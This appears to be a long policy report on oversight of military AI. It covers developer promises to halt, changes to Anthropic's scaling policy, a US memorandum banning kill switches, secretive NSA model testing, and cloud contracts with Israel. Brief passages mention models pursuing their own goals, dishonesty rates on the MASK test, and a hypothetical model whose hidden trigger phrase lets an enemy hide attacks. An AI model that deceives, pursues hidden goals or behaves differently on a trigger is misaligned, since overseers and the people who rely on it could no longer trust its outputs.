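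Waivers are another weakness. Slotkin's bill lets the secretary of defence personally waive its rule on autonomous weapons for up to a year and renew the waiver, but the secretary can't waive the nuclear and surveillance bans. The secretary must certify that extraordinary circumstances require the waiver and that the system is no more likely than trained human operators to do something its commander didn't intend. This test is stricter than the "urgent military need" in Directive 3000.09, but it compares error rates rather than total errors. Operators who get 2 percent of 100 decisions wrong make two mistakes, while a system with half that error rate makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions. The Pentagon would also produce both rates itself.

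Secrecy would limit enforcement. Slotkin's bill would require the secretary to notify Congress of each waiver within five days in an unclassified document, but would allow details to go in a classified annex. Members of Congress could read the annex and object, which is an improvement on a contract that only the parties can see. The bill contains no penalty for breaking its bans and gives nobody a right to sue, so members would have to rely on hearings, publicity and control of the budget. They also might not learn of a breach, because the bill requires notice only of waivers.

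Congress has had trouble tracking compliance with even the duties it has already imposed. The fiscal 2026 act told the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI by 1 April, but Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that it had done so. The act didn't require the Pentagon to tell anyone. The act's compulsory assessments of major AI systems apply only to those with at least 500 users a year, so a targeting tool that a few dozen planners use could escape them. Staff who work with such a tool may be the people most likely to reveal a violation. The Senate draft would direct congressional auditors to study the Pentagon's whistleblower protections and its use of nondisclosure agreements.

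## Promises to pause, restrict or withdraw a dangerous model

The bills in Congress would limit what the Pentagon does with AI models, but developers could still build and supply a model whose dangers they can't control. To prevent that, outsiders rely mainly on the companies' own promises to halt. Companies made the best known of these promises at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024.

### The Seoul promise

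Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each would set thresholds at which a severe risk became "intolerable", explain how it would keep its models below them, and publish this in a safety framework before the next summit. "In the extreme", the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize winner who led an international scientific report on AI safety, particularly welcomed the promise to halt.

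Each company chooses its own thresholds, decides whether a model has crossed them, and may change its approach if it publishes its reasons. The main outside check is the company's home government, which may help set the thresholds and evaluate models, and should receive details the company keeps from the public. This check works best when the government has no stake in the model, but for most signatories the home government is the United States, whose armed forces want to use the models.

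The commitments contain no exception for military models and no mention of recalling a model after delivery. However, the companies agreed to "further develop and deploy" models only while the risks stay below the thresholds, a condition that could cover continued use.

### The frameworks and their exceptions

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

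Several of these frameworks let a company take its rivals' behaviour into account. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it said it would announce the change and still protect its models better than that developer did. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that it might adopt its planned safeguards only if other developers adopted similar ones. xAI's August 2025 framework relied more on test scores. Its conditions for releasing a model included a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK.

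Anthropic's policy has changed the most, and its exception for rivals has grown with each major version.

| Version | Promise to halt | Exception for rivals' conduct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training if capabilities outrun safety procedures | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor close to causing a global catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Another developer passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
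| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Delay only in two defined competitive situations | Built into the promise |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | The same, with a note that Anthropic remains free to pause in other cases | The same |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, separates the safety measures that the company will take alone from "industry-wide recommendations". The company writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The recommendations include security strong enough to stop well-resourced states from stealing a model, a measure that Anthropic had previously presented as its own commitment. Williams and Freund stress that the company did not lower any protection already in place.

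Anthropic still promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. A model qualifies if it could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost, or if it coincides with an observed or expected doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to AI doing AI research. The first situation is that Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is that it has strong evidence that every competitor at or near that level has contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions.

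In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. That probably does not oblige it to delay anything. One condition for delay is clear evidence that nobody else will soon meet the threshold, which Anthropic could hardly have when OpenAI and Google are close behind. The other requires evidence about the safety work of every relevant rival. An outsider who accused Anthropic of breaking the promise would have to show what the company knew about its competitors.

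Anthropic's new policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which has no exception for what rivals do. Anthropic says it will admit when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, but it may go ahead partly because other developers' models pose similar risks. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve any decision that relies heavily on this argument. Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they explain why, and it did explain. But if that includes dropping the halt itself, the signatories promised very little.

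The policy has no separate rule for government customers. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports cover publicly deployed models and some that it uses internally, at a minimum those doing large-scale, fully autonomous research. A model available only to an intelligence agency would seem to fit neither category. Anthropic may choose to include such a model, and its Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. But the company may redact a report because of national-security restrictions or contractual obligations, and outside reviewers who see the full version are not allowed to reveal material redacted for those reasons. Anthropic does promise to disclose that each redaction exists.

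### Competition or military pressure?

Anthropic released version 3.0 on the day that Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, and some journalists connected the two events. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* placed the change "in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure campaign". In CNN's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, Duffy and Eadicicco also reported the new policy as part of the dispute, but wrote that the company was acting "in response to competition".

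The evidence favours competition over Pentagon pressure as the explanation for Anthropic's rewrite of its safety policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, told podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2025 that if Anthropic slowed down alone, some rivals would celebrate their better chances of winning and recruiting staff. The Pentagon did not ask Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions until that autumn. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators.

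The capabilities of Anthropic's models may also explain the timing. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automating research. The old policy would then have required the company to show how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that the old rules gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because the consequences could be so burdensome.

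The rewrite also gave the Pentagon nothing it had asked for. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to drop its two usage restrictions, which were not part of the Responsible Scaling Policy. OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that the company was still refusing two days later. SouthGATV's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* reported that Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, told CNN the change reflected confidence in the product, not military pressure. Horowitz was giving an outsider's opinion, and Anthropic may have become less willing to fall behind its rivals because it expected a costly fight with the government, but no public evidence supports that.

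The government may have contributed less directly, by not regulating. In a statement to Business Insider that Firstpost quoted, Anthropic blamed both "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. A law binding every developer would have removed much of the reason for the exception.

### Was it a broken promise?

Anthropic's exception for rivals dates from 2023, so a careful reader of the policy could have predicted something like the rewrite. But many people had heard a firmer promise. In the comments on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Odysseus. Karnofsky replied that his own writing had always discussed escape clauses and aimed to persuade governments to regulate, and that he had expected large revisions from the start.

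In the post, Karnofsky wished that people "simply evaluated whether the changes seem good on the merits". That is sensible for most company policies, but it misses the purpose of a commitment, which Schelling saw as giving up the freedom to reconsider. If Anthropic may drop a promise whenever it thinks that wise, outsiders have to rely on its judgement, just as they would without the promise.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But they had always doubted that the company would really pause, and they came to prefer the change to a promise it would not have kept. Anthropic was also more open than Google had been in 2025, because it published its reasons and kept the old versions online. However, they expect much less outcry if Anthropic admits to unacceptable danger in a Risk Report while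 justifying a release than if it had broken a pledge. In the earlier condition, the rewrite reduced L, the loss Anthropic would suffer from going ahead. They also fear that other companies will weaken their commitments without adding reports like Anthropic's.

### How companies kept easier promises

A promise to halt is among the most demanding a developer can make. There is better evidence about less demanding promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang and three colleagues, examines the eight commitments to the White House, which Apple joined the original signatories in making in July 2024. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company limits access to model weights to relevant staff. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the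 end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Judgements made | 480 (16 companies on 30 indicators) |
| Average score | 53 percent |
| Highest score | OpenAI, 83 percent |
| Lowest score | Apple, 13 percent |
| Average for protecting model weights | 17 percent, with 11 companies at zero |

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, took the top six places, with at least 60 percent each. They were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

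A company that scored zero may still have kept its word, because only one of the eight commitments required publication, and a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it. Some promises also fit some signatories poorly. Several companies that scored zero for protecting model weights do little model development of their own. The study therefore measured how much outsiders could confirm, which is what matters for credibility but may differ from how well the companies behaved. Even on these fairly undemanding promises, with no military customer asking for secrecy or exceptions, the companies' documents supported only about half of the indicators. The share would presumably be lower for work on classified networks.

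Checks on a single company can be more detailed. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted to several lapses under its first policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the effect on safety minimal. In its November 2026 review of Anthropic's August Risk Report, the independent evaluator METR said that the company had understated how much its AI progress was accelerating. METR had access to the company's internal data, and a reader of the public report alone would have struggled to discover the understatement.

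### The memorandum of June 2026

A customer may limit a developer's ability to withdraw a model, even when the developer wants to keep its promise to do so. In National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 of 5 June 2026, the White House ordered agencies to ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to interfere with an AI system that American forces depend on. Interference here means preventing the system's use, disabling or degrading it, or materially modifying it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

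The order covers what a company could do, so a developer may have to give up a remote off switch that it has never used. The memorandum's wording is also ambiguous. The phrase about approval may apply only to modifications, in which case agencies must ensure that a company cannot disable a system at all. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) applies the phrase to everything, stating that nobody may "disable, degrade, or modify" a system "without prior approval". On that reading, a developer could keep the switch as long as it needed officials' approval to use it. The law firm Crowell expects agencies to write the memorandum's principles into contracts (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026), and the wording of those contracts will probably settle the question for each supplier.

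Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies, including contracts on which the company is only a subcontractor. A developer that withdrew one model once would not obviously fit this description, but it might if it withdrew a model every time it found a serious flaw. An agency head may grant exceptions of up to a year, for example for urgent operations or testing, but must report each exception to two of the president's assistants within 30 days.

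The government's reason is that its AI tools must keep working in war. Soldiers who have planned an operation around a tool can be killed if it stops working halfway through, even if the supplier meant no harm. An enemy that broke into the company could also use its off switch. The memorandum promises the armed forces a supply chain that "cannot be severed in times of conflict". In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, says the government depends on technology it "cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". He sees the ban on "kill switches" as a way of managing that dependence, but adds that the memorandum does not settle who may decide what a deployed system can lawfully do.

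Horowitz, writing alongside him, saw more continuity with President Biden's policy than change and approved of making commanders accountable. But he questioned whether anyone would trust this administration to enforce the accountability it described.

### A recall in wartime

Suppose an army at war uses a developer's model to sort intelligence reports by urgency. Two months after delivery, the developer's researchers discover that the model marks any report containing a certain phrase as routine. An enemy who learned the phrase could use it to conceal an attack. The developer wants to withdraw the model until it has trained a replacement.

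Its safety framework may not require this. Anthropic's policy deals with catastrophic risks, meaning threats on the scale of human extinction or the destabilisation of global systems. A flaw that could lose a battle would usually fall short of that. If the flaw did qualify, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide what to do. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing deployment in cases that its firmer promises do not cover. The Seoul text points more clearly towards withdrawal if the risk exceeds a threshold and the developer can't reduce it, but it also leaves the decision to the developer.

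A developer's options for dealing with a dangerous model depend on where the model runs. On the military's own systems, where Claude Gov operates, the developer can only send a warning and offer a new version. If the model runs in a cloud service that the developer controls, the developer may be able to switch it off. The memorandum tells agencies to remove or control that power.

So the developer has to ask an official, who decides. The memorandum does not name that official, but it makes commanders and agency heads answerable for how their forces use AI, so the decision would probably fall to one of them, who would be free to agree. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, which includes being able to "take corrective action as needed". Nguyen takes this to mean the military must be able to cut off a system as soon as it goes wrong.

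A conscientious commander might still refuse to withdraw the flawed model. For example, a staff might receive 10,000 reports a day, of which 100 are urgent. The model misses five of the urgent ones. Without it, the staff can read only 2,000 reports, and would miss about 80 urgent ones if they picked at random. Keeping the model is clearly better, especially if someone searches every report for the dangerous phrase. But if the enemy has learned the phrase and found a way around the search, the five missed reports may be the five that matter most. Neither the developer nor the commander has enough information to decide well alone, because the developer understands the flaw better and the commander knows far more about the operation and the alternatives.

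If the developer switched the model off without permission, it would probably breach its contract. It might also face exclusion under the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of the 2018 procurement law. If the official refused permission, the developer would have nobody to appeal to and no right to sue under the memorandum. The flaw would probably be classified, so the public would not learn that a company had asked to recall a model and been refused. Under Gillibrand's bill, the armed services committees would at least hear of the flaw, but the developer still could not withdraw the model on its own.

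A contract could do better without threatening continuity of service. The developer might agree never to disable the model unilaterally. In return, the Pentagon might agree to answer any recall request in writing within a day or two, keep an earlier version ready as a fallback, and send each refusal to the congressional committees. The commander would keep control, but would have to sign any decision to continue using a model that its developer considered dangerous.

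Without terms like these, a developer has full control over a promise to withhold a model only until it delivers the model. Before delivery, forces do not depend on the model, so the memorandum's ban on disabling systems does not seem to cover a refusal to supply it, although Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act did. The White House also wants this period to be short, and ordered agencies to make the most advanced models available to national-security staff "without delay" and to close the gap between what they can use and what the public can. Three days earlier, President Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary government testing before public release, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reported. A developer with less time for its own tests is more likely to find the worst flaws after delivery, when someone else decides whether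 to withdraw the model.

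## Security agencies as testers, and what developers then disclose

Government testers could find some of those flaws before delivery, and testers with security clearances can study findings that a company could not safely publish. But outsiders learn something only if the testers report what they find. Since June 2026 the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, has had a leading role in American testing, and it has told the public very little about its tests.

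### The order of 2 June 2026

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a classified process for measuring AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

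The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive the model early, and help choose those partners. The public may get the model much later. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed up to 90 days of government access, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

The order does not require anyone to publish results. Officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and access to a model comes with confidentiality and nondisclosure terms. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that the government could widen or narrow its reviews without public notice. The process also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model could fall below the threshold even if it gave dangerous help with biological weapons or had no safeguard against the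 surveillance that Anthropic refused to support.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) called the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to probe the top models for weaknesses. But the NSA is part of the Pentagon, which buys the models and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Developers may find it hard to decline a voluntary test when the tester's parent department can exclude them from government work. *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, from the law firm McDermott, pointed to a further pressure, which is that the voluntary terms might evolve into a standard of care, the level of caution that courts expect of a responsible company.

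The order states that it does not require a licence or permit to release a model. But VandeHei reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He did not name the models or explain what power officials had used. If he is right, outsiders can no longer tell whether a developer delayed a model because of its own safety framework or because an official objected, so a delay would be poor evidence that the company keeps its promises.

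### Less publication after the order

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had been the government's main AI testing unit and shared findings with the public. On 5 May 2026 the department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would submit new models to its testers before release. The department later removed the announcement from its website, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI*.

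According to Gizmodo, The Wall Street Journal then reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the June order. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, raised the matter in a letter to two White House officials dated 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). In August Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked the Commerce Department to justify the blocked reports, the deleted documents and the White House's removal of two CAISI leaders.

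Some findings still came out. Khanna's letter (2026) quoted a preliminary evaluation by CAISI and its British counterpart, which found that the guardrails of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. One example does not establish a policy of publishing only foreign models' failures, and Khanna complained that CAISI was withholding other findings about Chinese AI. But if officials choose case by case what to publish, their silence about an American model does not mean that it passed its tests.

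The White House reviewed its testing framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only selected companies would know the details. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to this arrangement, but that the public still did not know which models the framework covered, what its thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. Smaller laboratories did not know either, although they might one day have to meet those thresholds. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing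 AI models remains hidden*).

Classifying the test questions makes sense because developers could train their models to answer them and attackers could learn from them. These reasons do not apply to the list of participating companies or the rules for choosing partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a paper on strengthening the order, objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

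### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute works with the security services but is part of the science ministry. Like the NSA, it can test only the models that developers agree to share.

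Before the change of name, the British institute and CAISI's predecessor published joint reports on Anthropic and OpenAI models that they had tested before release. In May 2024 the British institute reported results for five leading models under the names of colours, so readers could not tell which developer had made each one. It also keeps some of its test material private, for the same reasons as the Americans.

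The institute kept publishing its findings after it was renamed. In April 2026 it reported that Mythos, an Anthropic model skilled at finding software flaws, had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts. Outsiders could compare that figure with the results for later models and with Anthropic's own description of the model. A tester that focuses on security can therefore still inform the public, at least when it is a civilian body that doesn't buy the models or use the flaws they find. But outsiders cannot know how many of the institute's findings remain unpublished, or whether a developer has ever refused to give it access to a model.

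### Mythos

Anthropic briefed American officials about Mythos before announcing it in April 2026. It held back a full public release and gave the model to a limited group of companies and organisations, which used it to look for vulnerabilities. It limited access because software companies need time to repair flaws and their customers need time to install the repairs, while attackers can use a published flaw immediately.

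This secrecy had limits that helped outsiders. Anthropic described the model's abilities publicly, and dozens of organisations had access and could contradict its account. For flaws that it could not yet describe, it published hashes, which are short strings computed from a document. Changing even one letter produces a completely different string. When Anthropic later releases a report on a flaw, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had already written that report in April.

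Calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises it, so some suspicion was reasonable. The repaired flaws and the British test gave sceptics evidence that did not depend on Anthropic's word. But the restriction could only delay the danger. According to the Arms Control Association, experts soon realised that other companies, including some in China, had similar capabilities or would shortly.

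### The request to pause cryptography research

The NSA's dealings with developers over cryptography were much harder to follow. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been privately telling the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

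On 2 December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies said the discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". In a separate notice the same day, the NSA called them "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). A serious weakness that nobody can exploit yet would fit both descriptions, but outsiders could not confirm that the agencies meant this.

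The next day the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (as cited in Faisal, 2026). In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) did not mention a pause. They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, reported them promptly, and consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They also said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exact timelines.

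A day later, Reuters' sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused their research, Anthropic since October, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). VandeHei thought it unclear whether all of them had. If Reuters' sources are right, the joint statement left out the pause, which was the fact readers most needed to understand it. The companies wrote in the present tense that they test their models' cryptographic capabilities before release. That could be true during a pause in research if routine testing continued, but few readers would have guessed that anything had stopped.

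The case for secrecy is stronger here than it was for Mythos. Replacing encryption across the internet takes years, while a company can often repair a single program in weeks. Spies can also record encrypted messages today and read them once they have a method, so switching encryption does not protect what they have already copied. Even naming the affected algorithm would tell rivals where to look. Officials feared China might steal the work, according to VandeHei. People could also protect themselves without knowing the flaw, because the NSA published guidance on which encryption methods operators of sensitive government systems should remove.

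Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, accepts much of this. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) welcomes coordination with security agencies and calls responsible disclosure essential when defenders need time. But she objects to slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a system because many capable people have publicly tried to break it and failed, and she doubts that governments can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser discloses in the article that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument is common among cryptographers.

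The disagreement depends largely on how soon others would make the same discoveries. The companies say that two laboratories found weaknesses separately within months, which supports Goldwasser's position. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind. If that gap applies to cryptography and Chinese researchers kept working, the pause would have used up almost two-thirds of the American lead. A pause of a week or two, while officials worked out what the companies had found, would be much easier to defend.

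The NSA was also considering whether to require that it see significant findings first and that people in the AI industry hold American security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. One source told Reuters that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own research. Unlike a purely defensive agency, the NSA can benefit from weaknesses by using them to read other countries' messages. It has kept flaws to itself before, including one in Microsoft Windows. In 2017 hackers published an NSA tool that exploited that flaw, and criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Altman defended the government's role, saying on a podcast that officials were right to decide "who sees what when". He may well believe this, but he heads a company that serves the Pentagon.

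Anthropic and OpenAI could have published hashes of their findings in December, as Anthropic had done with Mythos, but their statement contained none. A hash would have let outsiders check later what the companies knew and when, without revealing anything about the weakness.

### Commercial secrets

Companies also withhold information for reasons unrelated to the state. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data when it criticised the company's August report, but an evaluator with such access may not be free to publish everything it sees. For example, a developer might let an evaluator measure how much AI is speeding up its research, then redact the most informative evidence from the published assessment because it could help other developers move faster.

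That reason would be partly about safety, since publishing a faster way to do AI research could speed up a race between developers. A company guarding its lead would also give that reason. Readers could not tell the two motives apart, but they would have a conclusion from people who had seen the evidence. If the evaluator marked the redactions, readers would also know that evidence was missing. They would have more reason to trust an evaluator that had criticised the company before.

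The developer could release the redacted evidence at any time, and customers, investors or a court might press it to, but it could not lift state secrecy. The two kinds of secrecy can also overlap. A developer embarrassed by a test result has a commercial reason to hide it, and classification would let it do so without admitting that reason.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) turns some voluntary disclosures into legal duties. Since January 2026, a large developer has had to publish a safety framework and follow it. Under the Act, a developer is large if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earned over $500 million in the previous year. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. When it deploys a new frontier model, it must also publish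 a report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risks and describes any role outside evaluators played.

Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could therefore examine a redaction later, even if the public never could. The qualification about secrecy is a weakness because a developer could argue that describing a classified test would reveal that it took place, and use that argument to give readers almost no explanation.

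The Act's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", so a developer need not assess, for example, how a lawful military operation might misuse its model. The Act's threshold is based on computing power, so a developer that learns to train dangerous models with less of it could stay below the threshold.

SB 53 still prohibits developers from misleading the public about catastrophic risk or their compliance with their frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That penalty is small compared with a $200 million contract, though a public lawsuit would do further damage. The law may not last in its present form. Pillsbury noted in June that members of both parties in Congress had drafted a bill to temporarily override some state AI laws.

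### When the law forbids an explanation

A government can also order a company to change its product and to keep the order secret. Early in 2025, Britain's Home Office served Apple with a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The Washington Post revealed the notice that February and reported that it demanded access to data protected by Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts users' cloud storage so that even Apple cannot read it. The Act forbids companies from disclosing such notices without the government's permission.

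Two weeks after the leak, Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain. It said it was disappointed and had never built a back door into its products, but did not say it had received a notice. In April 2025 a tribunal rejected the Home Office's request to keep even the basic details of Apple's legal challenge secret. The government's reason for secrecy is that criminals would abandon a service once they learned that police could read it. That concern is fair in an individual investigation, but weaker when a change affects millions of people who have done nothing wrong.

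Apple could signal that something had changed because it withdrew a visible feature. If it had complied quietly, its customers would have seen the same setting and the same promise. A comparable order might require an AI developer to keep conversations it had promised to delete, and its published policy could stay unchanged. It is uncertain whether the British power covers AI developers, since it applies to telecommunications operators, a term the Act defines broadly.

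Some companies have used a "warrant canary", a regular statement that they have received no secret order. They stop publishing it when they receive one. This works only if readers notice that the statement is missing and the law lets the company stop publishing it.

### What an outsider can still check

Outsiders can check a disclosure most easily when it concerns something they can observe or test for themselves.

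| Disclosure | What an outsider can check | What remains a matter of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework under SB 53 | Its wording, and the reasons given for each published change | Whether staff follow it |
| Test result for a released model | The result, by running a similar test | Whether a government version behaves the same way |
| Hash of a secret finding | That the document already existed, once the company publishes it | The finding's importance until then |
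| Redacted outside assessment | The evaluator's record, and whether it reports the redactions | The missing evidence |
| Promise to adopt new encryption | Which encryption the company's public websites accept | Its internal systems |
| Government review before release | Nothing, unless officials or the developer disclose it | The result, and whether a review took place |

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in their joint statement to move their systems to quantum-resistant encryption by the first half of 2027. After that, anyone who connects to their websites can check whether they have moved the public-facing part.

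Officials could make their own reviews easier to check without revealing any weakness. American intelligence agencies already publish yearly counts of some surveillance orders while keeping the targets secret. Similar counts of the models developers submitted and the models officials delayed or rejected would show whether VandeHei's account is right.

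## Cloud contracts with the Israeli military

In 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call used leaked documents to describe how the American companies Google, Amazon and Microsoft supply Israel's armed forces with cloud computing. Cloud customers rent storage, processing and AI tools in the supplier's data centres. Google and Amazon had reportedly agreed not to enforce their usage rules against Israel. Microsoft had kept its rules in force, and in September 2025 it enforced them against an Israeli intelligence unit.

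### Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to host data for Israel's government agencies, security services and military units for at least seven years. Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons was still in force at the time. In October 2025 the three outlets reported on Israeli Finance Ministry documents obtained by the Guardian, including a final version of the contract. The Wire republished +972's account.

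According to the documents, Google and Amazon may not suspend or restrict Israel's use of their services, even if they change their policies or Israel breaks their terms of service. A company that did so would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. Israel may "make use of any service" as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. These terms are much like the Pentagon's any-lawful-use clause, but add an explicit penalty for cutting the customer off.

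Israeli officials worried that foreign courts, shareholders or employees might push a supplier to end its service. Any government that moves military data onto a foreign company's systems has reason to worry about this, especially in wartime. Google's staff had forced the company out of Project Maven three years earlier.

The documents also describe a secret way for the cloud companies to warn Israel if a foreign court orders them to hand over its data and forbids them to disclose the order. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that American companies store abroad. To give the warning, a company would reportedly have to send Israel a payment within 24 hours. The amount in shekels would be the foreign country's dialling code followed by enough zeros to make four digits, so an American order (+1) would mean 1,000 shekels and an Italian one (+39) 3,900. If the order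 prohibited even this signal, the company would pay 100,000 shekels, about $30,000, without identifying the country.

Legal experts, including several former US prosecutors, told the Guardian that the arrangement was highly unusual and might break US secrecy orders. Others thought it could comply with the letter of the law but not its spirit. Israeli officials had noted that their demands "might collide" with US law.

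Amazon said it had no processes to "circumvent our confidentiality obligations". Google called the idea that it would evade its legal obligations "categorically wrong", and Israel's Finance Ministry said it was "baseless" to insinuate that Israel makes companies break the law. All three denied lawbreaking, but none plainly denied that the contract contains the clause. Google declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted, and neither company said whether it had ever sent a coded payment. The ministry said that "stringent contractual obligations" bind both companies, which is consistent with the reporting but does not confirm any particular term.

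The documents are therefore good evidence of what Israel demanded and, if the final contract is genuine, of what the companies signed. They do not show that anyone has used the code or that Israel has ever had to enforce the ban on suspension. The article quotes only short passages, so other parts of the contract could qualify them.

Google said that its terms of service and acceptable use policy still govern Nimbus. But according to an Israeli government memo written several months after the signing, the companies had agreed to "subordinate" their terms to the contract. The Intercept had earlier reported that Nimbus follows "adjusted" policies agreed between Google and Israel. Google's statement could be accurate if Google meant the adjusted policies, but anyone who read the ordinary ones would get a false idea of what Israel is allowed to do.

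### How Microsoft found a breach without reading the data

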